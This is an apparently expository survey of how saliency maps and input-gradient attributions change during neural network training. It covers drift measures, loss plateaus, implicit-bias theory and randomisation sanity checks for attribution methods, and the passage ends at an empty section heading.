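The two matrices are proportional whenever the bracketed matrix is a multiple of the identity, which means the signals reaching different units are uncorrelated and equally strong on average.

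Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove an exact match for a network trained on a single example if the first-layer weights start at 0 and only that layer is trained. If the weights start at nonzero values, $W^{T}W$ contains an extra term from initialisation, which can break the proportionality.

Their largest test used 121 classification tasks with tabular data. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, then measured the correlation between $G$ and the weight matrix product for each layer. The median correlations were above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlations were between 0.970 and 0.998.

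The design of the tabular test made agreement more likely. The researchers started the first layer's weights near 0, and subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones before calculating the product. The result therefore concerns the learned part of the weights, and is weaker evidence about networks that keep a large noise term.

Later work limits the claim further. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tansley, Massart and Cartis prove that in linear networks with $L$ layers and balanced initial weights, $W^{T}W$ is proportional to $G^{1/L}$, not to $G$ itself. They also construct nonlinear networks that fit the training data arbitrarily well but violate the relationship. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the power $\tfrac12$ and notes that the match is usually close but imperfect, and that it depends on initialisation, architecture, data and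 training procedure.

### Does the gradient select the features?

A close match between $G$ and the weights does not show that the gradients caused the weights to change, because the match can occur even when the first layer has learned nothing. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that it holds on average for any fixed first-layer weights when the inputs and the later weights are random and the later layers are infinitely wide.

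Radhakrishnan and colleagues got better evidence from a method that doesn't use a neural network. A kernel machine predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples, normally with a fixed measure of similarity. They fitted a kernel machine, computed its $G$, used $G$ to give influential features more weight in the similarity measure, and repeated the cycle. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the leading pattern in the resulting matrix correlated above 0.99 with the leading pattern in a trained network's first layer. Average gradients are therefore enough to recover these features, though the network may learn them in another way.

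They also compared two networks trained to detect glasses in photographs. One had a frozen first layer, so its maps could contain only recombinations of the initial weights. In the other, a pattern corresponding to glasses emerged in the first layer. Both fitted the training data equally well, so the training loss alone could not show which network had learned the pattern, but the second made far fewer mistakes on test images.

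In another experiment, a small star in the corner of each image indicated whether the picture showed an aeroplane or a truck. The network reached almost 100% training accuracy and about 80% test accuracy before the star appeared in its first-layer weights. With further training, the star emerged and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. The researchers designed the training set, which had 500 aeroplanes but only 53 trucks, to produce this delay, so the result shows that late changes are possible but not how common they are.

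A summary map can also reveal an unexpected feature. A network trained to recognise lipstick reached 90.79% test accuracy, yet the diagonal of $G$ highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points. This replacement test is stronger evidence than the map alone because it measures the effect of a large change.

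### Elliptic curves: from noise to small primes

*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) includes a tutorial by Qi that follows a saliency map through training. The data are 17,340 elliptic curves, which are cubic equations studied in number theory. The network predicts whether a curve has rank 0, meaning finitely many rational solutions, or rank 1, meaning infinitely many.

Each curve has 1,229 input values, one for every prime below 10,000. The value for a prime $p$ describes how much the number of solutions modulo $p$ differs from $p+1$, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. When averaged over all curves of the same rank, these values oscillate along the sequence of primes. The averages for the two ranks are near mirror images and differ most at small primes. This pattern, known as a murmuration, is not visible in a single curve.

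Qi trained a small one-dimensional convolutional network on 13,872 curves for ten epochs, and it classified 99.88% of the other 3,468 correctly. For each class, Qi then averaged the signed gradient of its logit over the held-out curves that the network assigned to that class, and divided the map by its largest absolute value. Three of the checkpoints show a clear progression:

- **Epoch 1:** unstructured noise
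- **Epoch 4:** smooth curves, nearly opposite for the two classes, with oscillations below about 4,000
- **Epoch 7:** strong concentration at small primes, mostly below about 2,000

The change from noise to structure fits the decomposition, and the final maps emphasise the region where the class averages differ most. Qi concludes only that the network gave weight to a region with a known signal, not that it discovered murmurations independently.

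The rescaled maps don't show what caused the concentration. The gradients at large primes may have shrunk, or they may have stayed the same while those at small primes grew, as with the fourth pixel in the example. The unscaled maps would show which happened. Averaging signed gradients can also hide primes whose gradients change sign between curves. The set of curves in each average changes whenever the network changes its predictions.

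The shapes are opposite partly because there are two classes. Cross-entropy pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so the learned parts of their gradients tend to be opposites. Qi attributes the smoothness to the convolution's shared weights and says a fully connected network would not produce it. The tutorial also trains a fully connected network but does not show its maps. Shared weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the same convolutional network produced noise at epoch 1.

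The tutorial reports accuracy only for the finished network, so we cannot tell whether the maps changed before, during or after the main improvement in predictions.

### Attribution size and concentration on image data

Attributions can be reduced to summary numbers and plotted over a whole training run. In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and computed attributions for both training and unseen images.

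They used two methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with an output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Neither method gives the plain input gradient. For each map, they calculated the overall size and the entropy, which is lower when the attribution is concentrated in fewer places.

In the version published in 2025, they report that attributions grew and entropy fell during training, whether or not the network generalised well. In their slides from the 2023 workshop, they are more cautious about Grad-CAM, describing its values as very volatile and without significant results. The evidence for the trend therefore comes mainly from LRP.

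Attributions can grow without the network relying more on the image. LRP divides up the output score, so larger scores can produce larger attributions even if the pattern stays the same. Entropy can also fall while the noise stays unchanged. In the four-pixel example, the entropy of the pixels' shares falls from 1.32 at the start to 0.87 at $c=5$, as two of the gradients grow in magnitude and the other two stay the same.

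The claim about generalisation needs a more controlled comparison. In the results shown, the FashionMNIST network fits well and the CIFAR-10 network overfits slightly, so the dataset and the degree of overfitting change together. Training on one dataset with and without overfitting would separate their effects.

### Running totals for brain scans

*MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation* plots loss gradients over ten epochs of training on scans from 100 patients. The input combined four types of MRI scan, with five neighbouring slices of each. Yi and colleagues kept a separate running total of the absolute gradients for each type of scan and each slice, adding to it at every iteration.

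The totals were highest for the central slice, where the network had to mark the tumours, and fell with distance from it. Among the scan types, the contrast-enhanced BRAVO scan often had the highest total at the end of training. But the curves could develop differently when the researchers repeated training with different initial weights and batch orders.

They also trained four networks while randomly hiding some of the scan types. With this training, the totals grew similarly across runs, at roughly equal rates for three types and more slowly for FLAIR, which highlights fluid. The slower growth for FLAIR was consistent with a test that didn't use gradients. Hiding FLAIR from one of these networks lowered the detection score only from 45 to 44, whereas hiding BRAVO lowered it to 37.

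A running total can never fall, so a large gradient early in training stays in it. The curve flattens when the current gradients are small, but this may only reflect a falling loss. In the four-pixel example, between $c=1$ and $c=5$, the loss gradient for the training image shrinks by a factor of ten while the gradient of $f$ becomes four times larger. A running total of the loss gradient would therefore flatten even though the network was becoming more sensitive.

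Yi and colleagues interpret similar curves to mean that the network learns at similar rates from each type of scan. But the rate of learning depends on the weight gradients, and input gradients measure sensitivity to the input. Plotting the value at each iteration for a fixed set of scans, next to the gradient of the log-odds, would show more clearly what had changed.

### Pictures of what each class responds to

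*Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training* (Punjabi and Katsaggelos, 2017) uses the input gradient to generate images through activation maximisation, which repeatedly changes an image in the direction that raises a class's output. This produces a synthetic picture for the class rather than an explanation of a particular photograph.

The 16-layer network VGG-16 was trained on 5,200 ImageNet photographs of tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers, with 400 kept for validation. Training started from random weights, and validation accuracy was 60% after one epoch, 83% after four and 93% after 23. The first saliency maps showed little. By epoch 4, green lines had appeared for the frog and pink shapes for the flamingo, and the maps still seemed to grow more complex after accuracy passed 90%.

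A second network started from weights trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It reached 96% accuracy by epoch 8 and produced more recognisable shapes. By epoch 20 its accuracy had fallen to 93%, although the training loss was still falling. Frog eyes and flamingo necks had begun to appear in the pictures for other classes, which Punjabi and Katsaggelos tentatively connect to overfitting.

These are visual impressions of four classes, without a numerical measure of complexity. The pictures also depend on the procedure that generated them, which applied a smoothing filter every four steps to make them easier to recognise. The pictures cannot show whether the network used a frog's eyes in a given photograph, or whether that photograph's saliency map changed.

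### Following features without gradients

Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, used statistical tests to look for the same kind of concentration. At different points in training, they tested whether a network's predictions were still related to a feature after accounting for the true class. If so, they concluded that the predictions used information in that feature. They ran three tests for each feature and took the majority result.

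In the simplest task, only two of 100 input values determined the class. Other networks distinguished handwritten threes from eights or classified skin lesions. Overall, the networks started with some subset of the features and came to rely on those with information relevant to the task.

This supports the idea that concentration during training is more than a side effect of gradients or rescaling. But the tests detect information in the predictions and cannot establish that changing a feature would change the output. For skin lesions, a network trained from scratch learned to use different features from one pretrained on ImageNet. The starting weights affected both which features the network learned to use and the noise in its maps.

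*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies networks that learn to choose actions by trial and error. It sums the saliency within meaningful regions of the image and tracks the totals through training. It also compares them under controlled conditions, relates them to the network's behaviour, and repeats the analysis with other saliency methods. A change that appears in both the regional totals and the behaviour is harder to attribute to how one map was scaled.

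## Whether the map stabilises when the loss curve flattens

A saliency map can keep changing after the loss curve flattens, so we have to measure the maps directly to find out whether they have settled. Some plateaus come before the network has learned the task. Others come late in training, when the loss is so close to zero that a thousandfold fall doesn't show on a linear-scale plot. With an optimiser that takes steps of fixed length, the loss can also stay flat while the weights keep changing.

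### Measuring drift

Drift is the change in the normalised map of a fixed input from one checkpoint to the next. To measure it, we choose a probe set $P$ of inputs and keep it the same throughout training, so that every change in the maps comes from the network. At checkpoint $t$, we compute the map of each input and divide it by its own size, which gives the normalised map $m_t(x)$. The average drift is

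$$D_t=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\Big(1-\mathrm{sim}\big(m_t(x),\,m_{t-1}(x)\big)\Big)$$

where sim is a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two patterns match. Replacing $m_{t-1}$ with the map from the final checkpoint shows how far the current map is from the one at the end of training.

Whether the map appears to stabilise depends on the similarity measure. Cosine similarity compares the values in the two maps, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. If the map of a three-word sentence changes from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to $(0.45, 0.35, 0.2)$, the order stays the same, so the Spearman drift is 0 and the cosine drift is 0.007. If it changes from $(0.335, 0.333, 0.332)$ to $(0.332, 0.333, 0.335)$, the entries barely change, but their order reverses, so the Spearman drift is 2, the largest possible value. Long inputs with many near-zero entries can therefore show a lot of Spearman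 drift among features that hardly matter.

Similarity to the final map is always 1 at the last checkpoint, because the final map is being compared with itself, so a rise to 1 doesn't show that the map has settled. Better evidence would be similarity that gets close to 1 long before training ends and stays there.

To judge whether a map has stabilised, we also need to consider the distance between checkpoints and how much change counts as noise. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, addresses both while studying which neurons in a language model respond to each element of Python code. The saved checkpoints are further apart late in training, so Wilam compares pairs at a fixed distance, such as 20,000 to 30,000 steps. To estimate the noise, Wilam drew the test prompts twice. The two sets of neurons found at the same checkpoint typically overlapped by 84%, so the choice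 of prompts alone can produce a difference of about 16%. For saliency maps averaged over a dataset, two separate probe sets would give a similar estimate of the noise.

### How small steps add up

Low drift between neighbouring checkpoints can still add up to a large change. Suppose a signed map turns by 1 degree between one checkpoint and the next, which is a cosine drift of only 0.00015. The total change after 90 checkpoints depends on how the turns combine:

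- If they all go the same way, the map has turned by 90 degrees, and its cosine similarity to the starting map is 0.
- If each turn goes in a new, unrelated direction, the total is about 9.5 degrees, and the similarity is 0.986.
- If they alternate back and forth, the map is back where it started.

The drift between neighbours is identical in all three cases, so a study also needs to compare checkpoints that are far apart.

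A theorem by Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, shows how the steps add up for AdamW, a widely used optimiser. The final prediction equals the initial prediction plus one contribution from each training step:

$$f_N(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}\alpha_s\,c_s(x)$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the learning rate at step $s$, and $c_s(x)$ depends on the training data, the weights and the optimiser's running averages. The formula reproduced every classification decision of three small networks when computed numerically.

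Eichin and colleagues do not divide predictions among input features, but if a network's activations are smooth, we can differentiate both sides of their equation with respect to $x$ to write the saliency map as the same kind of sum. In a ReLU network, the map can also jump when a unit switches on or off.

### Why a falling learning rate lowers drift

The learning rate scales every term in that sum, so lowering it slows changes in the map whether or not the network has finished learning. Many training schedules lower the rate linearly to zero. Over five epochs, the average rate in each epoch would then be 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the starting value.

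If each step turns the map in the same direction, by an angle proportional to the learning rate, the turns during epochs 2 to 5 are in the ratio 7:5:3:1. For small angles, cosine drift grows with the square of the angle, so it falls 49-fold between epoch 2 and epoch 5. The drift curve would look like convergence, although the map would still be turning in the same direction.

Under plain gradient descent, steps shrink as the loss gradient shrinks. Adam-family optimisers largely remove this effect because they divide by the recent size of the gradient. As Wilam notes, each step then moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. A flat loss is therefore a weaker guide to how fast the weights are moving.

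To test whether a map stabilises because the model has settled or only because the learning rate has fallen, we could continue training from one checkpoint twice on the same data, once with a constant rate and once with a falling one. The training of OpenCoder-1.5B, the model Wilam studied, was similar. It trained at a constant rate on about 2 trillion tokens, and a branch with a falling rate split off at 1.57 trillion. On the branch, the set of responding neurons changed more slowly for all 169 code elements. However, the mix of training data changed at the same time as the learning rate, so either change could explain the slowdown.

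### A test on fine-tuned language models

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measured drift while fine-tuning two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM. Fine-tuning means further training a network that has already learned from other data. Each model learned two tasks separately. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

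Dhayalkar ran each setting with three random seeds, for five epochs each. After every epoch, he computed gradient times input for the tokens of the same 500 validation examples, took absolute values and divided them by their sum. The drift was 1 minus the Spearman correlation between these scores and the previous epoch's, averaged over the examples. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$.

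The "reasoning stabilization point" is the earliest epoch $t$ at which

$$\frac{D_t+D_{t+1}}{2}\le\operatorname{median}(D_2,D_3,D_4,D_5)$$

It was epoch 3 in every run. Dhayalkar concludes that the attributions settle early, by the time accuracy levels off.

A second experiment added a shortcut to the training data. Each training example had a 0.8 probability of receiving an extra token that matched its label, while the validation examples received no extra token. The table gives average validation accuracy in both experiments.

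| Model and task | Epoch 3 | Highest | Epoch 3, planted shortcut | Highest, planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.21% | 91.21% | 88.03% | 89.87% |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.08% | 88.91% | 83.51% | 84.56% |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.40% | 92.09% | 89.68% | 90.63% |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.16% | 91.39% | 88.55% | 88.82% |

Accuracy at epoch 3 was 0.23 to 1.84 percentage points below its peak, so in some settings the models could still improve noticeably.

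Dhayalkar also measured the share of attribution that went to the planted token in 200 training examples. This share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy remained competitive, which he takes as a sign that attributions can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in accuracy.

The share exposed the shortcut only because Dhayalkar knew which token to look for. The drift curve was less informative because it gave epoch 3 both with and without the shortcut, and it was computed on examples without the planted token. Accuracy also gave some indication of the shortcut, since at epoch 3 it was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than in the same setting without the shortcut.

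### Why the rule almost always gives epoch 3

The rule's definition largely determines its result. If drift falls at every epoch, the middle two of the four values are $D_3$ and $D_4$, so the median is their average. The left-hand side of the rule at epoch 3 is the same average, so the condition holds there with equality. It fails at epoch 2 because $D_2$ is larger than $D_4$.

For example, drift values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have a median of 0.25. The two-epoch averages are 0.40 at epoch 2 and 0.25 at epoch 3, so the rule gives epoch 3. Drift values of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 also give epoch 3, even though the attributions would be changing almost as much at the end as at the start.

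Dhayalkar also suggests a window of three epochs, which again gives epoch 3 for any steadily falling drift. His description in words is stricter than the formula because it requires drift to stay below the threshold in consecutive epochs. Applying that requirement to each epoch's drift would always give epoch 4, because $D_3$ is above the median and $D_4$ is below it.

When drift falls steadily, the rule gives an epoch roughly in the middle of the run, so a longer run gives a later epoch. With a window of two, the rule gives epoch 6 for a run of ten epochs and epoch 11 for a run of 21.

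Dhayalkar reports that drift dropped early and then stayed low, and a curve of that shape yields epoch 3. The agreement between models, tasks and seeds is therefore weak evidence that the attributions settled at that point. The early drop could be real, but he does not state whether the learning rate was constant, and a falling rate would lower the drift by itself. The study also compares drift with validation accuracy instead of training loss. A fairer test would use a threshold chosen in advance, several checkpoints per epoch and a longer run at a constant learning rate.

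### Slow settling after the loss has flattened

Theory gives a clearer answer for one kind of late plateau. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) study a linear classifier that can perfectly separate two classes. The classifier is trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), with a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

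Once the classifier gets every example right, the loss on an example with margin $m$ is close to $e^{-m}$. Gradient descent raises the smallest margins at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, so $e^{m}$ grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$. The margin therefore grows like $\log t$, and the loss falls like $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights follow

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

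where $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. To get the direction of the weights, we divide by their length, which grows like $\log t$. The influence of the remainder on the direction therefore shrinks only like $1/\log t$.

Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold. But $\log t$ only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, so the error in the direction roughly halves. It would not halve again until about step one trillion.

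The theorem applies to the four-pixel example from the previous section. The saliency map there is the weight vector, and $\hat w$ is $(1,0,-1,0)$. With a learning rate of 1 and the loss summed over the two training images, the weights are about $(7.1,-0.2,-6.7,0.25)$ at step 1,000 and $(14.0,-0.2,-13.6,0.25)$ at step 1,000,000. In the table, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

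| Quantity | Grows or shrinks like | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per training image | $1/t$ | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Size of the loss gradient on a training image | $(\log t)/t$ | 0.014 | 0.000028 |
| Size of the logit-difference gradient | $\log t$ | 14.3 | 28.1 |
| Angle between the map and its final direction | $1/\log t$ | 2.5° | 1.25° |

Over this period, the loss map becomes about 500 times fainter while the gradient of the logit difference doubles. In a larger dataset, the loss map would fade faster for examples far from the boundary. If an example's margin grows twice as fast as the smallest margin, its output error falls like $1/t^2$, so its loss gradient shrinks about 500,000-fold.

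The normalised map barely changes here because it was already within 2.5 degrees of its final direction at step 1,000. The theorem gives the rate at which the remaining error shrinks, but not its size. Because that rate is so slow, comparing neighbouring checkpoints is a poor test at this stage. The map turns by only 1.25 degrees over 999,000 steps, so the difference between neighbouring checkpoints would be close to zero even if the map had not yet reached its final direction.

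#### How far this applies to real networks

Soudry and colleagues extend the result to deep ReLU networks in which only one layer trains, the units stop switching on and off, and the loss goes to zero. For each training input, the output and its gradient with respect to the input are then both linear in the trained weights. So if that gradient doesn't vanish in the limit, its direction also converges at the $1/\log t$ rate.

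They also trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the length of the last layer's weight vector grew from 20.3 to 27.5. The validation error fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using a plateau in the training loss or the validation loss itself to decide when to stop training. They did not compute saliency maps, so the experiment only shows that the weights kept growing.

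The result depends on the optimiser. In a two-feature example, Adam ended in a different direction from gradient descent, although both classified all the training data correctly. Soudry and colleagues also describe a later method that divides by the size of the gradient and converges at a rate of $(\log t)/\sqrt t$. This quantity shrinks about 16-fold between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000, so the direction can settle much faster than under plain gradient descent.

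### Plateaus before the network has learned the task

The loss can also flatten while it is still high. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) study this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* using sparse parity. Each input is a string of $n$ random values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ values matter. When $k = 3$, knowing two of the relevant values doesn't help predict the product, so accuracy does not improve gradually with partial progress.

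In most of the networks they trained, the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped suddenly. To see whether anything happened during the plateau, they tracked the first-layer weights and the largest change in any weight since the start of training. The weights on the relevant inputs grew steadily while the loss and error stayed flat. The loss began to fall visibly only once these weights were larger than all the others.

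These weights directly determine the saliency map in the simplest network they used, a single unit $f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient is $\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,w$, so wherever $\sigma'$ isn't 0, the normalised absolute map is the vector of absolute weights divided by the largest of them. The map therefore changes when the weight on a relevant input grows relative to the others.

Barak and colleagues also analyse an idealised network in which we can calculate the timing. The inputs are split into $k$ equal groups, each with one relevant value. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. All weights start at 1, and on average over all inputs, gradient descent changes only the relevant ones. With three groups, each relevant weight follows

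$$v(t)=\frac{1}{1-t}$$

where $t$ is the fraction of the total time until the error reaches 0. Within a group, the map is proportional to the weights. The table uses their approximation for the error, with 1,000 inputs per group.

| Fraction of training time | Relevant weight | Each other entry in the normalised map | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50.0% |
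| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 49.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

Once 90% of the time has passed, the relevant input has ten times the gradient of any other in its group, but the network is still barely better than guessing. In this calculation, the error stays flat while the training loss, which is the negative average product of label and output, $-v^3$, falls from the start. The ordinary experiments are better evidence about flat loss curves because the loss plateaued in them too.

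The plateaus do not occur in every network. Wide networks with polynomial activations improved steadily from the beginning when they trained on large batches.

#### Modular arithmetic

*Emergence in non-neural models* follows input gradients more directly, using a matrix called the average gradient outer product. As in the comparison with the final map described above, the paper compares the matrix at each stage with its final version, using cosine similarity. The task is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 61.

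Since this similarity has to end at 1, a second measure, circulant deviation, is useful. For addition, the finished matrix contains a striped block that is nearly constant along its diagonals. Circulant deviation measures how much the entries vary along those diagonals, and is 0 when each diagonal is constant.

When a kernel machine was refitted at each iteration, the training loss was zero throughout, and the test loss stayed flat for about eight iterations while both measures gradually improved. The test loss for the correct output alone was just as flat, so averaging over 61 outputs had not hidden an earlier improvement.

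Networks with one hidden layer showed the same pattern for a shorter time. Both measures improved for 5 to 10 epochs while the test loss stayed high. However, the training loss fell during this period, so only the test curve did not reflect the change in these networks.

A further experiment links the stripes to the task. The researchers transformed the inputs with random striped matrices, then trained new networks on 17.5% of the possible pairs. These networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks trained on the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000. The change in the gradients during the flat period was therefore useful for the task.

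### Plateaus caused by the optimiser

An optimiser can also create a plateau by overshooting. For example, if the loss is $z^2$ and the optimiser always moves $z$ by a fixed distance $\eta$ towards the minimum, then starting from $z=\eta/2$ it jumps to $-\eta/2$ and back forever, and the loss stays at $\eta^2/4$. Other weights that have only a small effect on the loss can improve for a long time without visibly lowering it.

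Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studies this effect with Muon, an optimiser whose update length does not depend on the size of the gradient. A "student" network learned to reproduce the output of a "teacher" that responds to only a few input directions. Kumar scored from 0 to 1 how well the leading directions of the student's average gradient outer product matched the teacher's.

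The loss went up and down on alternate steps for thousands of steps. In the examples Kumar plots, its average over each pair of steps stayed nearly constant or rose, while the student's gradients kept turning towards the teacher's directions. Over the second half of training, the match for the worst-recovered direction was still improving in 29 of 33 settings and had settled by the midpoint in the other four. In three of those 29, it ended below 0.2, so the student had not recovered every direction.

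In deeper networks, Kumar produced the plateau by freezing every layer after the first. The average loss then stayed within 5% in almost all runs, while the match improved by 0.38 to 0.53. The loss fell when Kumar unfroze the later layers.

This is direct evidence that input gradients can change in a useful way while the training loss is flat, though under unusual conditions. When Kumar trained the first layer of the deep networks with gradient descent or Adam instead, the loss fell. The experiments also used an exact form of Muon without momentum. In the deep networks, the usual approximate version and the momentum settings Kumar tried disrupted the pattern of gradients improving while the loss stayed flat.

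### Stable predictions with changing neurons

Wilam's study covers a much longer plateau in a more realistic network. For 16 of the 169 code elements, the grammar restricts what comes next, so Wilam could measure the loss at those positions. During the last 96% of training, at a constant learning rate, the loss was flat in 20 of the 24 measurements and rose in the other four.

Over the same period, the set of neurons that responded most to each code element kept changing. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, the share of neurons that left the set, beyond the 16% expected from noise, fell from 40% to 30%. The set never settled for any of the 169 elements. To check that the method could detect settling, Wilam added artificial examples of it to the data, and the method found 99% of the abrupt ones.

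The neurons' roles in prediction also changed. At the end of training, removing the current set raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the set identified early in the plateau had no clear effect beyond that of removing a random set.

Wilam measured how far the weights in one layer moved over 20,000 to 30,000 small steps. If successive steps were independent, this distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps. The weights moved 65% of that expected distance early in training and 30% late in training, so the steps increasingly cancelled each other, but not completely.

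None of this shows that the model's saliency maps were changing, because different sets of neurons can compute the same function. If their outputs match at an input and for every small change to it, their input gradients there match too. Equal training losses don't guarantee this, because they constrain the outputs only at the training points. Measuring how much the input gradients changed between Wilam's checkpoints would show whether the maps changed along with the neurons.

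## How attribution methods compare in tracking training and across repeated runs

A map that stays the same late in training may mean that the network has settled or that the attribution method is insensitive to the network's weights. Researchers can test for this insensitivity by changing a network drastically and checking whether the map changes too. Researchers also train several equally accurate networks and compare their maps for the same image. If those maps differ, a single map reflects the training run as well as the data.

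### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method cannot help to debug a network if its map stays the same when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. They randomised the weights of one block of layers after another, from the output down to the input, and recomputed the map each time. Separately, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. The largest network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and the smaller ones classified MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing.

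The gradient and Grad-CAM maps clearly changed. Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed in any network, even when all the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that also sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM heatmap.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. After the weights in several blocks were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the absolute values of the maps still had rankings similar to the original's. With the signs included, the Spearman correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

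The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a mixed result for SmoothGrad, whose map changed a lot but ended up looking like a noisy drawing of the image's edges instead of pure noise.

### Why the outline survives

Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0, whatever the weights are. If 80% of an image's pixels are 0 and 20% are 1, multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients produces two maps that are 0 at the same 80% of pixels. These shared zeros give the maps' absolute values a Spearman correlation of 0.98. With the signs included, the expected correlation is 0.

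In a similar experiment, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed input by random vectors and found that the input dominates the product, especially when most of the input is zero. They also cite a proof that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and one form of LRP equal gradient times input in ReLU networks with no biases and a baseline of zero. The same caution therefore applies to those methods.

Convolution can also produce an outline without training. Suppose a network applies one 3×3 kernel, then a ReLU, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is the sum of the kernel weights that connect it to active units. Nine units take the pixel as input, so the gradient has at most $2^9=512$ possible values. Within a uniform area, the units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up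 in the map even if the kernel is random.

### Why Guided Backpropagation barely changes

A network with one hidden layer and no biases shows the cause. Let

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)$$

with independent random weights centred on zero. A unit is on only if $w_j\cdot x$ is positive, so the weight vectors of the active units point towards the image $x$ on average. The ordinary gradient multiplies each of these vectors by $a_j$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The copies of the image then cancel on average, leaving noise.

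Guided Backpropagation drops the units with negative $a_j$, so the copies no longer cancel. If the first-layer weights are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, and the positive output weights have mean $\bar a$, the expected map is

$$\frac{n}{4}\,\bar a\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

This is the image multiplied by a constant. About a quarter of the units contribute, because half are on and half of those have positive output weights. The calculation covers only this simple network, but Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical study that found partial recovery of the input more generally.

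### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an extreme case because it cannot classify anything. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared two trained networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels until its training accuracy passed 95%. The second network could reach that accuracy only by memorising the examples, and its test accuracy was no better than chance.

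The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially between the two networks, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also kept the digit's shape, although many signs changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for explanations from a properly trained network.

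Papers differ on how many methods passed. Adebayo and colleagues name two, the gradient and Grad-CAM, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also reports that only two methods passed fully. Ye and Farnia (2025) count SmoothGrad as well in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. A method that returned new random noise every time would pass all of them, because its maps would never resemble one another. The similarity scores therefore cannot rank the methods that pass. The choice of similarity measure can also reverse a result, as the correlations of 0.98 and 0 show.

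*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some of the apparent failures may come from the tasks instead of the methods. In MNIST, for example, the digit is almost the only thing in the picture. A network that memorises shuffled labels can tell the training images apart only by the pixels that differ between them. A method that highlights the digit both for this network and for one trained on the true labels could therefore be right both times. A fairer test would use images in which the two networks had to rely on different regions.

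This objection is weaker for Guided Backpropagation under random weights, because the copy of the image in the calculation above appears without any task or training.

### Comparing maps at real checkpoints

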